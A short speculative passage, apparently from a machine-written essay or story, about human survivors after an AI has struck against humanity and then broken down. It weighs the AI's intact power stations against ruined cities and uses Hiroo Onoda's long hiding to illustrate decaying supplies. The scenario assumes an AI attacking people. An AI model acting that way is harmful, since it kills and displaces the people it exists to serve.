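If the AI broke down instead, its power stations and machine tools might be in much better condition than the ruins of human cities. But survivors would have to learn that it was gone. If they stayed hidden for 29 years, as Hiroo Onoda did after arriving on Lubang, the petrol would be useless, most medicines would have expired, and an engineer who was 50 at the time of the strike would be 79.
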